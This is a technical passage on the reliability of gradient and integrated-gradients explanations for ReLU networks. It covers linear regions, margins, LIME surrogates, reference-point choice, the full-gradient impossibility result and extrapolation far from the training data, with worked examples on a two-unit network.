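The sign is plus when a unit switches on and minus when it switches off, and each term uses the values of aⱼ and ∇zⱼ at that crossing. Suppose a path in one dimension crosses 1,000 boundaries, each of which changes the slope by 0.002. If every change is upward, as in the approximation to x² in the previous section, the slope rises by 2. If the signs are random, the net change is typically about 0.06 in size, because the typical size of a sum of n random steps grows with √n. If the signs alternate, the slope stays within 0.002 of its starting value.

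In the two-unit network, the changes in the gradient cancel over a full circle around (0.5, 0.5). The gradient starts at (1, 3), and the four boundary crossings add (1, −1), subtract (2, 2), add (−1, 1) and add (2, 2), which returns it to (1, 3).

The margin is a very cautious measure of how far an explanation holds, because a network with tiny margins can still have a nearly constant gradient over a much wider area if the gradient's jumps at region boundaries are small or cancel. Zhang and Wu found that gradients change little between neighbouring regions, so a network can be approximately linear across many of them.

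### Measurements on larger networks

For larger networks, even finding the margin takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network, a common type of image classifier, on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Each photograph has about 270,000 input values, and the exact calculation would take about that many forward passes per image. They considered this too demanding without a cluster of graphics processors.

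For each of 1,024 test photographs, the researchers searched for an altered version whose gradient differed as much as possible from the original's, keeping every pixel value within 8/256 of the original. They measured the difference as the sum of the absolute changes over all entries of the gradient. Because the gradient is constant inside each region, its own derivatives could not guide the search, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined the best of 4,800 candidates.

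Training for larger regions helped far less here than on MNIST. The median of the largest change found fell 6%, from about 1,118 to 1,047, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 81%. For the worst photograph, the change fell from about 5,474 to 3,883. These figures are lower limits, since a better search might find larger changes. Training also had to estimate the penalty roughly, from a small random sample of the input values.

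Altering the photographs changed the predicted category for only 42 of the 1,024 with the ordinary network and 40 with the other. Checking only whether the predicted category stayed the same would have missed nearly all the changes in the explanations.

More recent measurements compare the gradient's predictions with the network's actual output, without locating boundaries. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. The encoders included ResNet-50, a ReLU network, and several transformers, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2. For each of 1,000 photographs, the team moved away from the image in 2,048 random directions and compared the change in the encoder's output with the change the gradients predicted. They recorded the first step size at which the two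 differed by more than 10% in average size or direction.

The median step size at which the linear prediction failed ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. One gray level is a typical change of one brightness step per pixel. Storing an image with 256 brightness levels introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, so for every encoder except DINOv2, the prediction usually failed at changes smaller than the rounding in the image file. Even with a tolerance of 50%, the medians were only 0.17 to 1.23 gray levels.

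Random directions are also a favourable test, because the gradient is least reliable in the direction where it predicts the largest effect. In the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive, at least 90% of the images passed the 10% limit before 0.1 gray levels. For four of the encoders, including ResNet-50 and CLIP, the median distance at which images passed the limit was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest step in the experiment. The encoders' outputs changed less in this direction than the gradient predicted, so the gradient exaggerated their sensitivity to changes of ordinary size.

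Region boundaries cannot fully explain the length of the linear range, because CLIP has smooth activations and still had a shorter range than ResNet-50 in random directions. In residual networks with random initial weights, the linear range shrank in inverse proportion to depth, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a more favourable result for small networks on MNIST. It reports how far an image can move before the cosine between the true output and the linear approximation falls below 0.95. In trained networks, this distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. Before training, it was 0.2 to 0.4 in all directions. These distances are hundreds of times the median margin of 0.0006, so a network can stay roughly linear far beyond the first boundary. However, the test is lenient, because the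 whole output can keep its direction even when the gradient poorly predicts how the output changes.

Measuring the distance from each layer's own input to that layer's boundaries can substitute for the margin and takes less computation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calculates this distance for deep residual networks by dividing each unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector. This requires no gradients, but it gives a distance between internal representations. Earlier layers may stretch or shrink changes to the image, so this number does not indicate how far the image itself can change before reaching a boundary.

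### Exact explanations of whole regions

For small networks, another approach is to compute the linear function of each region in use. OpenBox, Chu and colleagues' version, finds the activation pattern of each training example and stores the matrix T and constant t for every new pattern. The row of T for a class lists the weights that count for or against that class. Every input in a region gets the same explanation, and that explanation is exact.

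OpenBox also gives the inequalities that define the region, leaving out those that do not form one of its sides. These explain why this linear function applies and not a neighbouring region's. For (0.8, 0.7) in the two-unit network, a gradient explanation gives only the weights (1, 3), while the full explanation would also include the conditions x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2.

The test networks had ten hidden units. One distinguished pictures of ankle boots from bags and used 78 regions, and the other distinguished coats from pullovers and used 23. Even with so few regions, only about half of the test images had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. In the network of Lee and colleagues, every test image had its own region, so the guarantee that images in the same region share an explanation would not have applied to any pair of test images.

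Explanations that are exact within neighbouring regions can still differ from each other, because each region's weights depend only on its own activation pattern. At a boundary, the two explanations differ by aⱼ∇zⱼ, and ordinary training does not directly limit the size of this product. Two inputs can therefore be arbitrarily close and still have very different explanations, both exact.

*Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, by Dethise and Canini, applies a similar idea to a chosen range of inputs. The method uses a mixed-integer program to find every activation pattern in that range, then gives the weights and boundaries of each region. One example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streaming video from 25 measurements. Dethise and Canini varied two of these, the network speed and the amount of video in the buffer, and held the rest at their averages. The resulting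 map shows that the chosen quality jumps from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and is never 1,200, although that setting is available. Sampled explanations could suggest that 1,200 is never chosen in this range, but a complete map is needed to establish it.

In another example, Dethise and Canini trained a network to imitate a known function of five inputs. In each part of the input space, some of these inputs have no effect on the function's output. In several regions, an input that should have been irrelevant had a larger weight than one that mattered. The explanation accurately described a network that had learned the function incorrectly. The examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but Dethise and Canini state that their approach does not work for vision or language models.

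### Linear surrogates that span several regions

Sometimes the person who wants an explanation can query a model but cannot see its weights. A common solution is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input. The best-known method, LIME, creates altered copies of the input, runs the original model on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the input. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attribution.

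An ordinary linear fit recovers a region's weights if all the samples are in that region, but mixes the weights of several regions if the samples span them. If the samples come from a normal distribution centered on the input and the fit is plain least squares, the coefficients approach the average gradient over the samples as the number of samples grows, so each region counts in proportion to its share of the samples. The table gives the result for the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.7).

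| Standard deviation of the samples | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 2.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.80 |

The first row matches the gradient because almost no samples fall beyond the margin of 0.071. The other rows describe each feature's average effect over a neighbourhood, and none of them is the gradient of any region. These averages may be more useful to someone interested in changes as large as the neighbourhood. Readers need the width of the samples to know whether the coefficients describe a gradient or an average effect.

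*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recover exact weights from outputs alone. Inside a region, the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is a linear function of the d input features with d + 1 unknown numbers, so the outputs at d + 1 points are enough to solve for them. But if any of those points belongs to a region with different weights, the solution is wrong with probability 1 for at least one pair of classes, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

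The remedy is to add one more point, which gives d + 2 equations for d + 1 unknowns. A solution then almost never exists unless all the points share the same linear function. The method samples points from a cube around the input and halves the cube's width until the equations have a solution. For networks with 484 hidden units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this took between 10 and 11 rounds on average, which shrank the cube to roughly a thousandth of its original width. Each round queries 785 new points, so one explanation takes about 8,000 queries.

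No fixed sampling distance would have worked as well. Even at a distance of 0.0001, one of the methods that Cong and colleagues tested drew samples from another region for 1% of the MNIST images. At much smaller distances, the model's outputs become almost identical and rounding errors dominate. A version of LIME that penalizes large coefficients also failed at small distances, because it fitted a constant that gave the features almost no weight.

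A surrogate's predictions can also differ from those of the model it is supposed to explain. Chu and colleagues found that LIME's linear models gave very different predictions from the network that distinguished coats from pullovers, including "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Dethise and Canini ran LIME and SHAP, another sampling method, repeatedly on the same input and got different importance scores each time. When two LIME explanations differ, some of the difference may therefore come from the random samples rather than from a boundary between the inputs.

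The same problem affects methods that smooth an explanation to make it easier to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) attributes the noise in gradient explanations to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks. Popular alternatives such as Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas of an image, in effect explain a smoother surrogate of the network. The paper defines and measures the "explanation gap" between the surrogate and the original.

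## How the reference point changes an attribution

Integrated gradients can combine the gradients of several linear regions into one attribution. The reference point determines which regions the method combines and how much weight each one gets. Moving the reference point can change the ranking of the features, and even the sign of an attribution, without changing the model, the input or the prediction.

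### The regions along the path

If a share pᵣ of the straight path from a reference point x′ to an input x lies in region r, where the gradient is gᵣ, then integrated gradients is a finite sum:

IG(x) = (x − x′) × Σᵣ pᵣgᵣ

The multiplication is feature by feature. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) derives the total change in output the same way, by following the slope from one region to the next.

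When the reference point and the input are in the same region, the path between them stays inside it, because regions are convex. The sum then has one term, and integrated gradients equals the gradient times the input minus the reference point, taken as a single difference. The table applies this to the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.7), where the output is 0.9.

| Reference point | Average gradient on the path | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 | Sum |
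|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1/3, 5/3) | −0.27 | 1.17 | 0.9 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The attribution to x1 is negative in the first and last rows, for different reasons. When the reference point is (0, 0), most of the path lies in a region where raising x1 lowers the output. When it is (1, 1), raising x1 raises the output everywhere on the path, but x1 falls from 1 to 0.8. A reader who sees only a negative number cannot tell these cases apart.

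The straight path is also a choice, since completeness holds for any path between the same two points. Starting from (0, 0), if x1 rises to 0.8 first and x2 then rises to 0.7, the attributions are −0.8 for x1 and 1.7 for x2. If x2 rises first, they are 0.9 and 0. Averaging the two orders gives 0.05 and 0.85, which are the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. The attribution for x1 is now slightly positive, whereas the straight path from the same reference point gave −0.27.

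Researchers have proposed many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that introduces an image's large structures before its fine details, because the straight path introduces both at once and accumulates noisy gradients. The paper proves that its path preserves the image optimally at each level of detail, but states that this does not make the attributions faithful to the model.

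### Two networks that differ only by a shift

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows how much an attribution can depend on the reference point by comparing two networks that behave identically. A first-layer unit computes w · x + b. Adding a fixed vector m to every input raises this sum by w · m, and lowering the bias by w · m cancels the change. The values passed to every later layer are therefore unchanged, and so are the predictions and gradients.

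The first network Kindermans and colleagues used had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second had the same weights but took pixel values from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to offset the shift of −1. Both were 98.3% accurate. They argued that a reliable method should give both networks the same attribution, a requirement they named input invariance. They also tried a shift that added a checkerboard pattern to every image.

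| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient times input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients from zero | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | Same | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

The zero reference point fails the first test because an image of zeros is black for the first network and white for the second. One attribution therefore compares the digit with a black image, and the other compares it with a white image.

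The same effect occurs in the two-unit network. Shifting both features by −1 changes its units to ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and the input from (0.8, 0.7) to (−0.2, −0.3). The output and gradient are still 0.9 and (1, 3), but gradient times input changes from (0.8, 2.1) to (−0.2, −0.9). Integrated gradients from zero changes from (−0.27, 1.17) to (−0.2, −0.9) because zero now corresponds to the original point (1, 1), as in the last row of the earlier table.

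The black image passes the first test because Kindermans and colleagues filled it with the lowest pixel value in the data, which moves from 0 to −1 with the data. It fails the second because it stays uniform while the shift varies from pixel to pixel. The difference between the input and the reference point then contains the checkerboard shift, which appears in the attribution. PatternAttribution passes both tests because it derives its reference point from how the data vary, and adding the same shift to every input does not change that.

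A shift can also be designed to make gradient times input display a chosen pattern s for one image x. Kindermans and colleagues set m = s / ∇f(x) − x, dividing pixel by pixel, so that multiplying the gradient by the shifted image x + m gives exactly s. They used a hand-drawn cat as the pattern and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, from both zero and black, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The cat is easy to notice, but they point out that a similar manipulation of an audio or language model would be much harder to catch.

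### Moving the reference point with the data

The natural remedy is to shift the reference point along with the data, and for integrated gradients this works exactly. The second network's output at any point u is the first network's output at u − m, so the path from x′ + m to x + m in the second network crosses the corresponding regions in the same proportions as the path from x′ to x in the first. The difference between the endpoints is also unchanged, so the attributions are identical for every shift, including the checkerboard and the cat.

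Tan (2022) made this reply and tested it in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. Moving the zero reference point along with a uniform shift of 0.5 restored the original explanation, as it should. Tan reported that this failed for a cross-shaped shift and attributed the failure to a distorted curve of the model's uncertainty. Algebraically, however, moving the reference point with the shift must restore the explanation whatever the shift's shape. Tan's curve also covers only uniform images, which a cross-shaped shift would be expected to distort.

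One possible cause is the type of network. A fully connected layer has a separate bias for each unit, so it can absorb any shift. A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in the image and generally cannot absorb a shift that varies between pixels. Tan trained networks of both types. If the cross-shaped test used a convolutional network, the two networks would not have computed the same function.

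The reply therefore answers the charge that integrated gradients is inconsistent, but it does not help someone who leaves the reference point at zero without knowing what zero means after preprocessing, which often shifts the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple model of chaotic weather. Gradient times input has an implicit reference point of zero. In the model's original coordinates, the system never reaches the zero state, but after standardization zero is the average state.

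Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalizing the data to undo the shift before computing attributions, but they add that other transformations would still cause problems. Moving the reference point also keeps any flaw in the original choice, so if black was a poor reference point for the first network, its shifted counterpart is equally poor for the second.

### Why no attribution can have both properties

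Gradients pass both of these tests, and they are constant within each region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that an attribution cannot, in general, be both constant within each region and complete.

Srinivas and Fleuret define weak dependence as the requirement that, within a region, the attribution depends only on the region's weights and constant. If completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output, the two requirements conflict in most regions, because the output varies within the region while the attributions stay fixed. Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader definition, under which an attribution is complete if some formula recovers the output from the attribution and the input. The weights of a linear function without a constant meet this definition, because multiplying them by the input and adding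 up the products gives the output.

With D features, a region's linear function has D weights and one constant, D + 1 numbers in total. A weakly dependent attribution has to compress these into D numbers, so two different linear functions must receive the same attribution. Any formula that uses only the attribution and the input would then give the same output for both functions everywhere in the region. Since two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region, no such formula can give the correct output for both.

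Adding a reference point does not generally help. The formula can now use the attributions at both points and has to recover only the difference in output. But if the points are in different regions, this difference depends on the constants of both regions, which the attributions do not preserve. The proof tacitly assumes that attributions vary continuously with the weights and constants. Otherwise, one could pack D + 1 numbers into D by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does anything like that.

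The constant has no effect in two cases. In a network without biases, every region's constant is zero, so the gradient is enough to recover the output. If the input and the reference point share a region, the constant cancels, which is why the attribution from (0.6, 0.5) in the earlier table is just the gradient times the difference between the input and the reference point.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features. It equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. From (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these attributions:

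| Input | Share of path with gradient (1, 3) | Share with gradient (3, 1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | 1/3 | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | 3/4 | (10, 6) |

The three inputs are in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. But the attribution ranks x2 first at one input, ranks x1 first at another, and ranks them equally at the third.

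This function has jumps, so no ReLU network computes it exactly, but continuous networks behave the same way. In the two-unit network, with (0, 0) as the reference point, x1 gets an attribution of −0.27 at (0.8, 0.7) and 0.86 at (2, 1.5), even though both inputs have the gradient (1, 3). Such results are to be expected if the attribution describes the whole path, although Srinivas and Fleuret call them counter-intuitive. The results mislead only readers who take the attributions for local sensitivities.

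Their own solution is to report more numbers. The full gradient lists the gradient with respect to the input and also a contribution from each bias, calculated as the bias times the output's rate of change with respect to it. For any ReLU network,

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

so the full gradient is complete, and it is also constant within each region. In the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.7), the bias of h1 accounts for the −2 that gradient times input leaves out.

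The bias contributions are harder to interpret than they look. After the shift of −1, the features contribute −1.1 and the bias contributes +2, although the network's behaviour has not changed. The explanation now includes the constant that belonged to no feature, but the constant's size and sign still depend on the data's encoding. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the contributions into a single map and acknowledge that this map cannot have both properties.

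### Zero attributions beside a switch

A path average can also miss a switch entirely. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* shows this with the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). At the origin, the unit's weighted sum is −2, so the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). On the path from (−1, −1) to the origin, the sum rises from −4 to −2, so the unit stays off and every gradient is zero. Integrated gradients is therefore also (0, 0), even though the output is 0.1 at (2.1, 0).

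The gradient and the path average from (−1, −1) are both zero at the origin, which is about 1.41 from the boundary. They are also both zero at (0.999, 0.999), which is only 0.0014 from the boundary. By contrast, the path from (2, 2) to the origin spends its first half in the region where the unit is on, so its average gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the change of −2 in each feature gives an attribution of (−1, −1).

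The zero attribution is correct for the path, because the output never changes along it, although HETA describes it as a failure of integrated gradients. It does not show that the features don't matter nearby.

HETA's proposed remedy includes second derivatives, which measure curvature and can help with smooth activations. In a ReLU network, however, they are zero inside every region, so they would miss this switch too. HETA also measures the effect of masking part of the input, which can reveal a switch if the masked input falls on the other side of the boundary. For a piecewise-linear network, the margin formula is more direct because it gives the distance to the boundary even when every gradient of the output is zero.

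### Finding every crossing on a path

The region-by-region sum is exact, but software usually estimates it by sampling the gradient at evenly spaced points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every crossing between regions, and uses it to measure the error of that estimate.

ExactLine finds the crossings layer by layer, as the counting method of Hanin and Rolnick does. If a unit's weighted sum is z₀ at the start of a linear piece of the path and z₁ at the end, it reaches zero at the fraction

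α = −z₀ / (z₁ − z₀)

of the way along. If α is between 0 and 1, the algorithm cuts the piece there. For the two-unit network, the sum of h1 goes from −1 at (0, 0) to 0.5 at (0.8, 0.7), so α is 1/1.5, or two-thirds.

ExactLine also handles convolutional layers and max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small window. For max-pooling, it cuts the path wherever a different value becomes the largest. ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. To get exact integrated gradients, Sotoudeh and Thakur evaluate the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiply it by the change in the input over that piece, and add up the results.

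They compared this with the usual estimate for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs, using a black image as the reference point. Following common advice, they used enough samples that the attributions added up to approximately the change in output.

| Network | Average error of the usual estimate | Gradients for the exact result | Samples for 5% error, standard rule | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
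|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The check can miss errors of this size because it tests only the total. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the output rises at the same rate on both parts of the path to (4, 4). A single sample at the starting point gives (4, 12), which passes the check because it has the correct total of 16. The exact attribution is (10, 6), so the estimate ranks the features in the wrong order.

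The last three columns are more encouraging, because a few hundred samples were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact result even though the paths crossed thousands of regions. Neighbouring regions must therefore have had similar gradients, or the differences must have largely cancelled. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

The standard rule uses the gradient at the start of each step, while the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the start and end. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, although it was less accurate for some images. They also advise running ExactLine on a test set to decide how many samples a particular network needs.

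### Choosing a reference point

An exact calculation still depends on the reference point, and the usual default of zero has a known defect. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference point always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two values. With a black reference image, a black object can therefore receive no attribution even if the classifier relies on it. Sarpong and Commey call the zero reference point "often pathological" for this kind of reason, since black pixels are features too. They add that an average of the training data is closer to realistic inputs but can still be very unusual.

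*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reference point should be neutral for the model as well as for the person looking at it. For a classifier, this puts it on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. The paper's algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds points on this boundary, then selects one for each input. The aim is to give the sign of an attribution a clear meaning. For example, if a larger hippocampus moves a patient towards the healthy class in a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, its attribution for that class should be positive.

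Tan's closely related proposal uses the input for which the model's class probabilities are most even. With two classes, any such input is on the decision boundary. On artificial data where the relevant features were known, reference points near such inputs gave the most accurate attributions. For real digits, the relevant features were not known, so Tan compared the results with a combination of other explanation methods, which is weaker evidence. Morasso and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

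Requiring the reference point to be neutral does not determine which point to use, because a decision boundary contains infinitely many points. Suppose the two-unit network puts an input in the positive class when its output exceeds 0.5. Both (0.7, 0.6) and (1, 0.5) are then neutral. For the input (0.8, 0.7), the first gives the attribution (0.1, 0.3) and the second gives (−0.2, 0.6), so the sign of x1's attribution depends on which boundary point is chosen.

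Another approach is to average over many reference points. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such methods, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws its reference points from the training data. Averaging reduces the dependence on any single point, but it can hide differences between the individual attributions. If the training inputs of the two-unit network are spread evenly along the line x2 = x1 − 0.1, with x1 between 0.3 and 1, the average attribution at (0.8, 0.7) is about (0.06, 0.36). The individual attributions to x1 range from −0.2 to 0.25, so the small average does not mean that x1 has little effect. Reporting the range as well would avoid this misunderstanding.

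Recent measurements suggest that the effect of the reference point varies greatly between models. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested a variant of integrated gradients on the piecewise-linear ResNet101 and on EVA-02, a transformer. Reference images of a single constant color scored about the same as black on most measures. Standard normal noise cut EVA-02's localization score, which measures how well an attribution picks out the object, by three quarters but hardly changed ResNet101's. A random color for each image made no difference to EVA-02 but made ResNet101's attributions about a hundred times less stable. These are average scores, so two reference points with equal scores could still give different explanations for the same image.

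Averages can also look stable when individual explanations are not. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, analysed a classifier that detects depression from recordings of brain activity in 140 people. The ranking of the recording channels stayed fairly similar when they changed the reference point, but they ranked the channels by absolute attributions averaged over time, people and five trained models. Taking absolute values hides changes of sign, and averaging smooths out differences between single recordings. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence about which channels matter overall than about why the model classified one patient as it did.

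Benchmarks cannot easily identify the best reference point either, because many of them also require choosing one. A deletion test replaces the features with the highest attributions and measures how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the replacement value determines which methods are optimal. If the test replaces features with zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods. If it uses uniform noise, the plain gradient is optimal. The first result holds because setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, which is exactly its gradient-times-input attribution.

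When an explanation has a definite purpose, that purpose can determine the reference point. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Mamalakis and colleagues examined a network that predicts the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. With a reference point of 0°C everywhere, the attributions explained why the prediction was 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they highlighted broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference point, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the reference point, they explained only why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and they were small everywhere.

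Higgs and colleagues also trained a ReLU network to forecast the chaotic weather model, whose known equations let them calculate what each type of attribution should be. For all but one method, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the values calculated for their own type. The correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33 when the team compared methods with an implicit zero reference point to the values for methods with an explicit one, or the reverse. An attribution can thus be accurate for one comparison and almost useless for another, so anyone who reports it should state the reference point in the original units, such as degrees or euros, along with any preprocessing.

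## Inputs far from the training data

Near the training data, a network's gradient can change within a tiny distance. Much further out, region boundaries become sparse and the gradient eventually stops changing, so local explanations look very stable. This stability follows from the geometry of piecewise-linear functions, whether or not the network's outputs there make sense.

### Scaling the activations of an image classifier

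Multiplying a network's hidden activations by a constant can change what they mean, even though their direction stays the same. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, and the predicted class changed to cheetah. Researchers often treat a direction as a feature, such as "big cat", and the size of the activation as the feature's strength, but that does not fully explain why the prediction changed.

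A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range of magnitudes. Black and colleagues predicted that region boundaries would mark the limits of this range, so the predicted class would tend to change where the activation crossed a dense band of boundaries.

They tested this on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They took the activations of an early layer, scaled them by various factors, and passed each result through the remaining layers. For each factor, they recorded the class scores and the density of nearby boundaries. These boundaries divide the space of hidden activations rather than the space of images, but the geometry is the same because the remaining layers also form a piecewise-linear network.

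The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. As the activation grew beyond its original size, it crossed fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed. Black and colleagues call their prediction "only partially supported" and conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range. The peak also appeared when they scaled random noise, so it does not depend on starting from a real image. An untrained network showed no peak.

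The predicted class can change without the input crossing a region boundary. Within a region, each class score is a linear function of the scaling factor, and the lines for two classes can cross inside the region. Suppose again that the two-unit network puts an input in the positive class when its output exceeds 0.5. Along the ray from the origin in the direction (2, 1), the output reaches 0.5 at (1, 0.5). The prediction changes at that point, but the gradient explanation is (1, 3) on both sides of it.

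Black and colleagues' second prediction, that there would be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, was better supported. For each pair of images, they counted the units whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two activations. This density was slightly higher for different classes in the trained network, but not in an untrained one, and the difference grew towards the output. The p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ is strong evidence that the difference exists, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. The count also misses any unit that switches on and off again between the two images. Özkan and Hirsch's results on tumour data, where training added switches between the classes, are consistent with this finding.

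### Why the gradient stops changing

The outer boundaries are sparse because every ray, a straight line that starts at some input and continues forever in one direction, eventually stays in one linear region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. A network with N units has at most 2^N regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the activation pattern is fixed and the gradient is constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for rays from the origin, and the same argument works from any starting point.

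In the two-unit network, inputs in the direction (2, 1) have the form (2s, s). The weighted sum of h1 is 3s − 1 and that of h2 is s, so both units are on for every s above 1/3.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | −0.2 | (−1, 1) | 0.14 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 3) | 0.35 |
| (20, 10) | 48 | (1, 3) | 7.1 |
| (200, 100) | 498 | (1, 3) | 70.7 |

The margin at (200, 100) is 1,000 times the margin at (0.8, 0.7). In the last region a ray enters, each weighted sum grows in proportion to the distance travelled while its gradient stays fixed, so the margin also grows unless the ray runs parallel to a boundary.

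Integrated gradients also stabilizes. Only 1/300 of the path from the reference point (0, 0) to the input (200, 100) lies in the region where the gradient is (−1, 1), so the average gradient is about (0.993, 2.993), almost the same as the gradient at the input.

The proof does not give the distance to the last boundary. For random networks with one input, the formula of Özkan and Hirsch implies that if the density of switches has fallen to half its peak at a distance t₀ from the origin, only about 6% of all switches are more than 10t₀ away. The proof also does not explain the peak that Black and colleagues found. They suggest that it is related to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, but say they are not sure.

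The untrained network may have lacked such a peak partly because of its biases. Networks often start training with most of their biases at zero. If all biases are zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by that number without changing its sign, so a ray from the origin never crosses a boundary.

### Stable explanations of arbitrary behaviour

In the earlier example, the training data for the two-unit network lay on the line x2 = x1 − 0.1, with x1 between 0.3 and 1. Those data don't determine what the output should be at (200, 100). The explanation at that point is exact and holds over a huge area, but it need not reflect anything the network learned from data.

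*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measures how wrong such an extrapolation can be. The researchers trained a small network to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. Its slope there was 5.5, close to the slope of x² at the edge of the training range, which is 6, but far from the slope of x² at 200, which is 400. A gradient explanation would correctly report the network's slope as 5.5, but this would be badly wrong as a description of how x² changes at that input.

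This network used GELU units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but fitting x² generally takes some units that grow to the left and some that grow to the right. The outputs of 14 of 15 networks of various widths kept growing in both directions.

Extrapolation can also succeed. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the kink at zero continues the function beyond that interval with almost no error, since |x| is itself piecewise linear. Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must include every kink. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will miss the other 47. The gradient is equally stable whether the extrapolation is right or wrong, so people need outside knowledge of the true function to tell whether it is right.

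### Unbounded regions around ordinary inputs

The last region on a ray is unbounded, meaning that it goes on forever in at least one direction. Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for this. They write a region as the inputs that satisfy Wx ≤ v, where each row of W points out of the region across one unit's boundary. The region is bounded if and only if

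- W sends no vector except zero to zero, and
- the rows add up to zero for some choice of weights that are all at least 1.

The second condition means that some set of positive weights makes the outward directions sum to zero, which closes the region off on every side. A linear program can check this. In the two-unit network, the region around (0.8, 0.7) has outward directions (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both first entries are negative, so no positive weights can cancel them and the region is unbounded.

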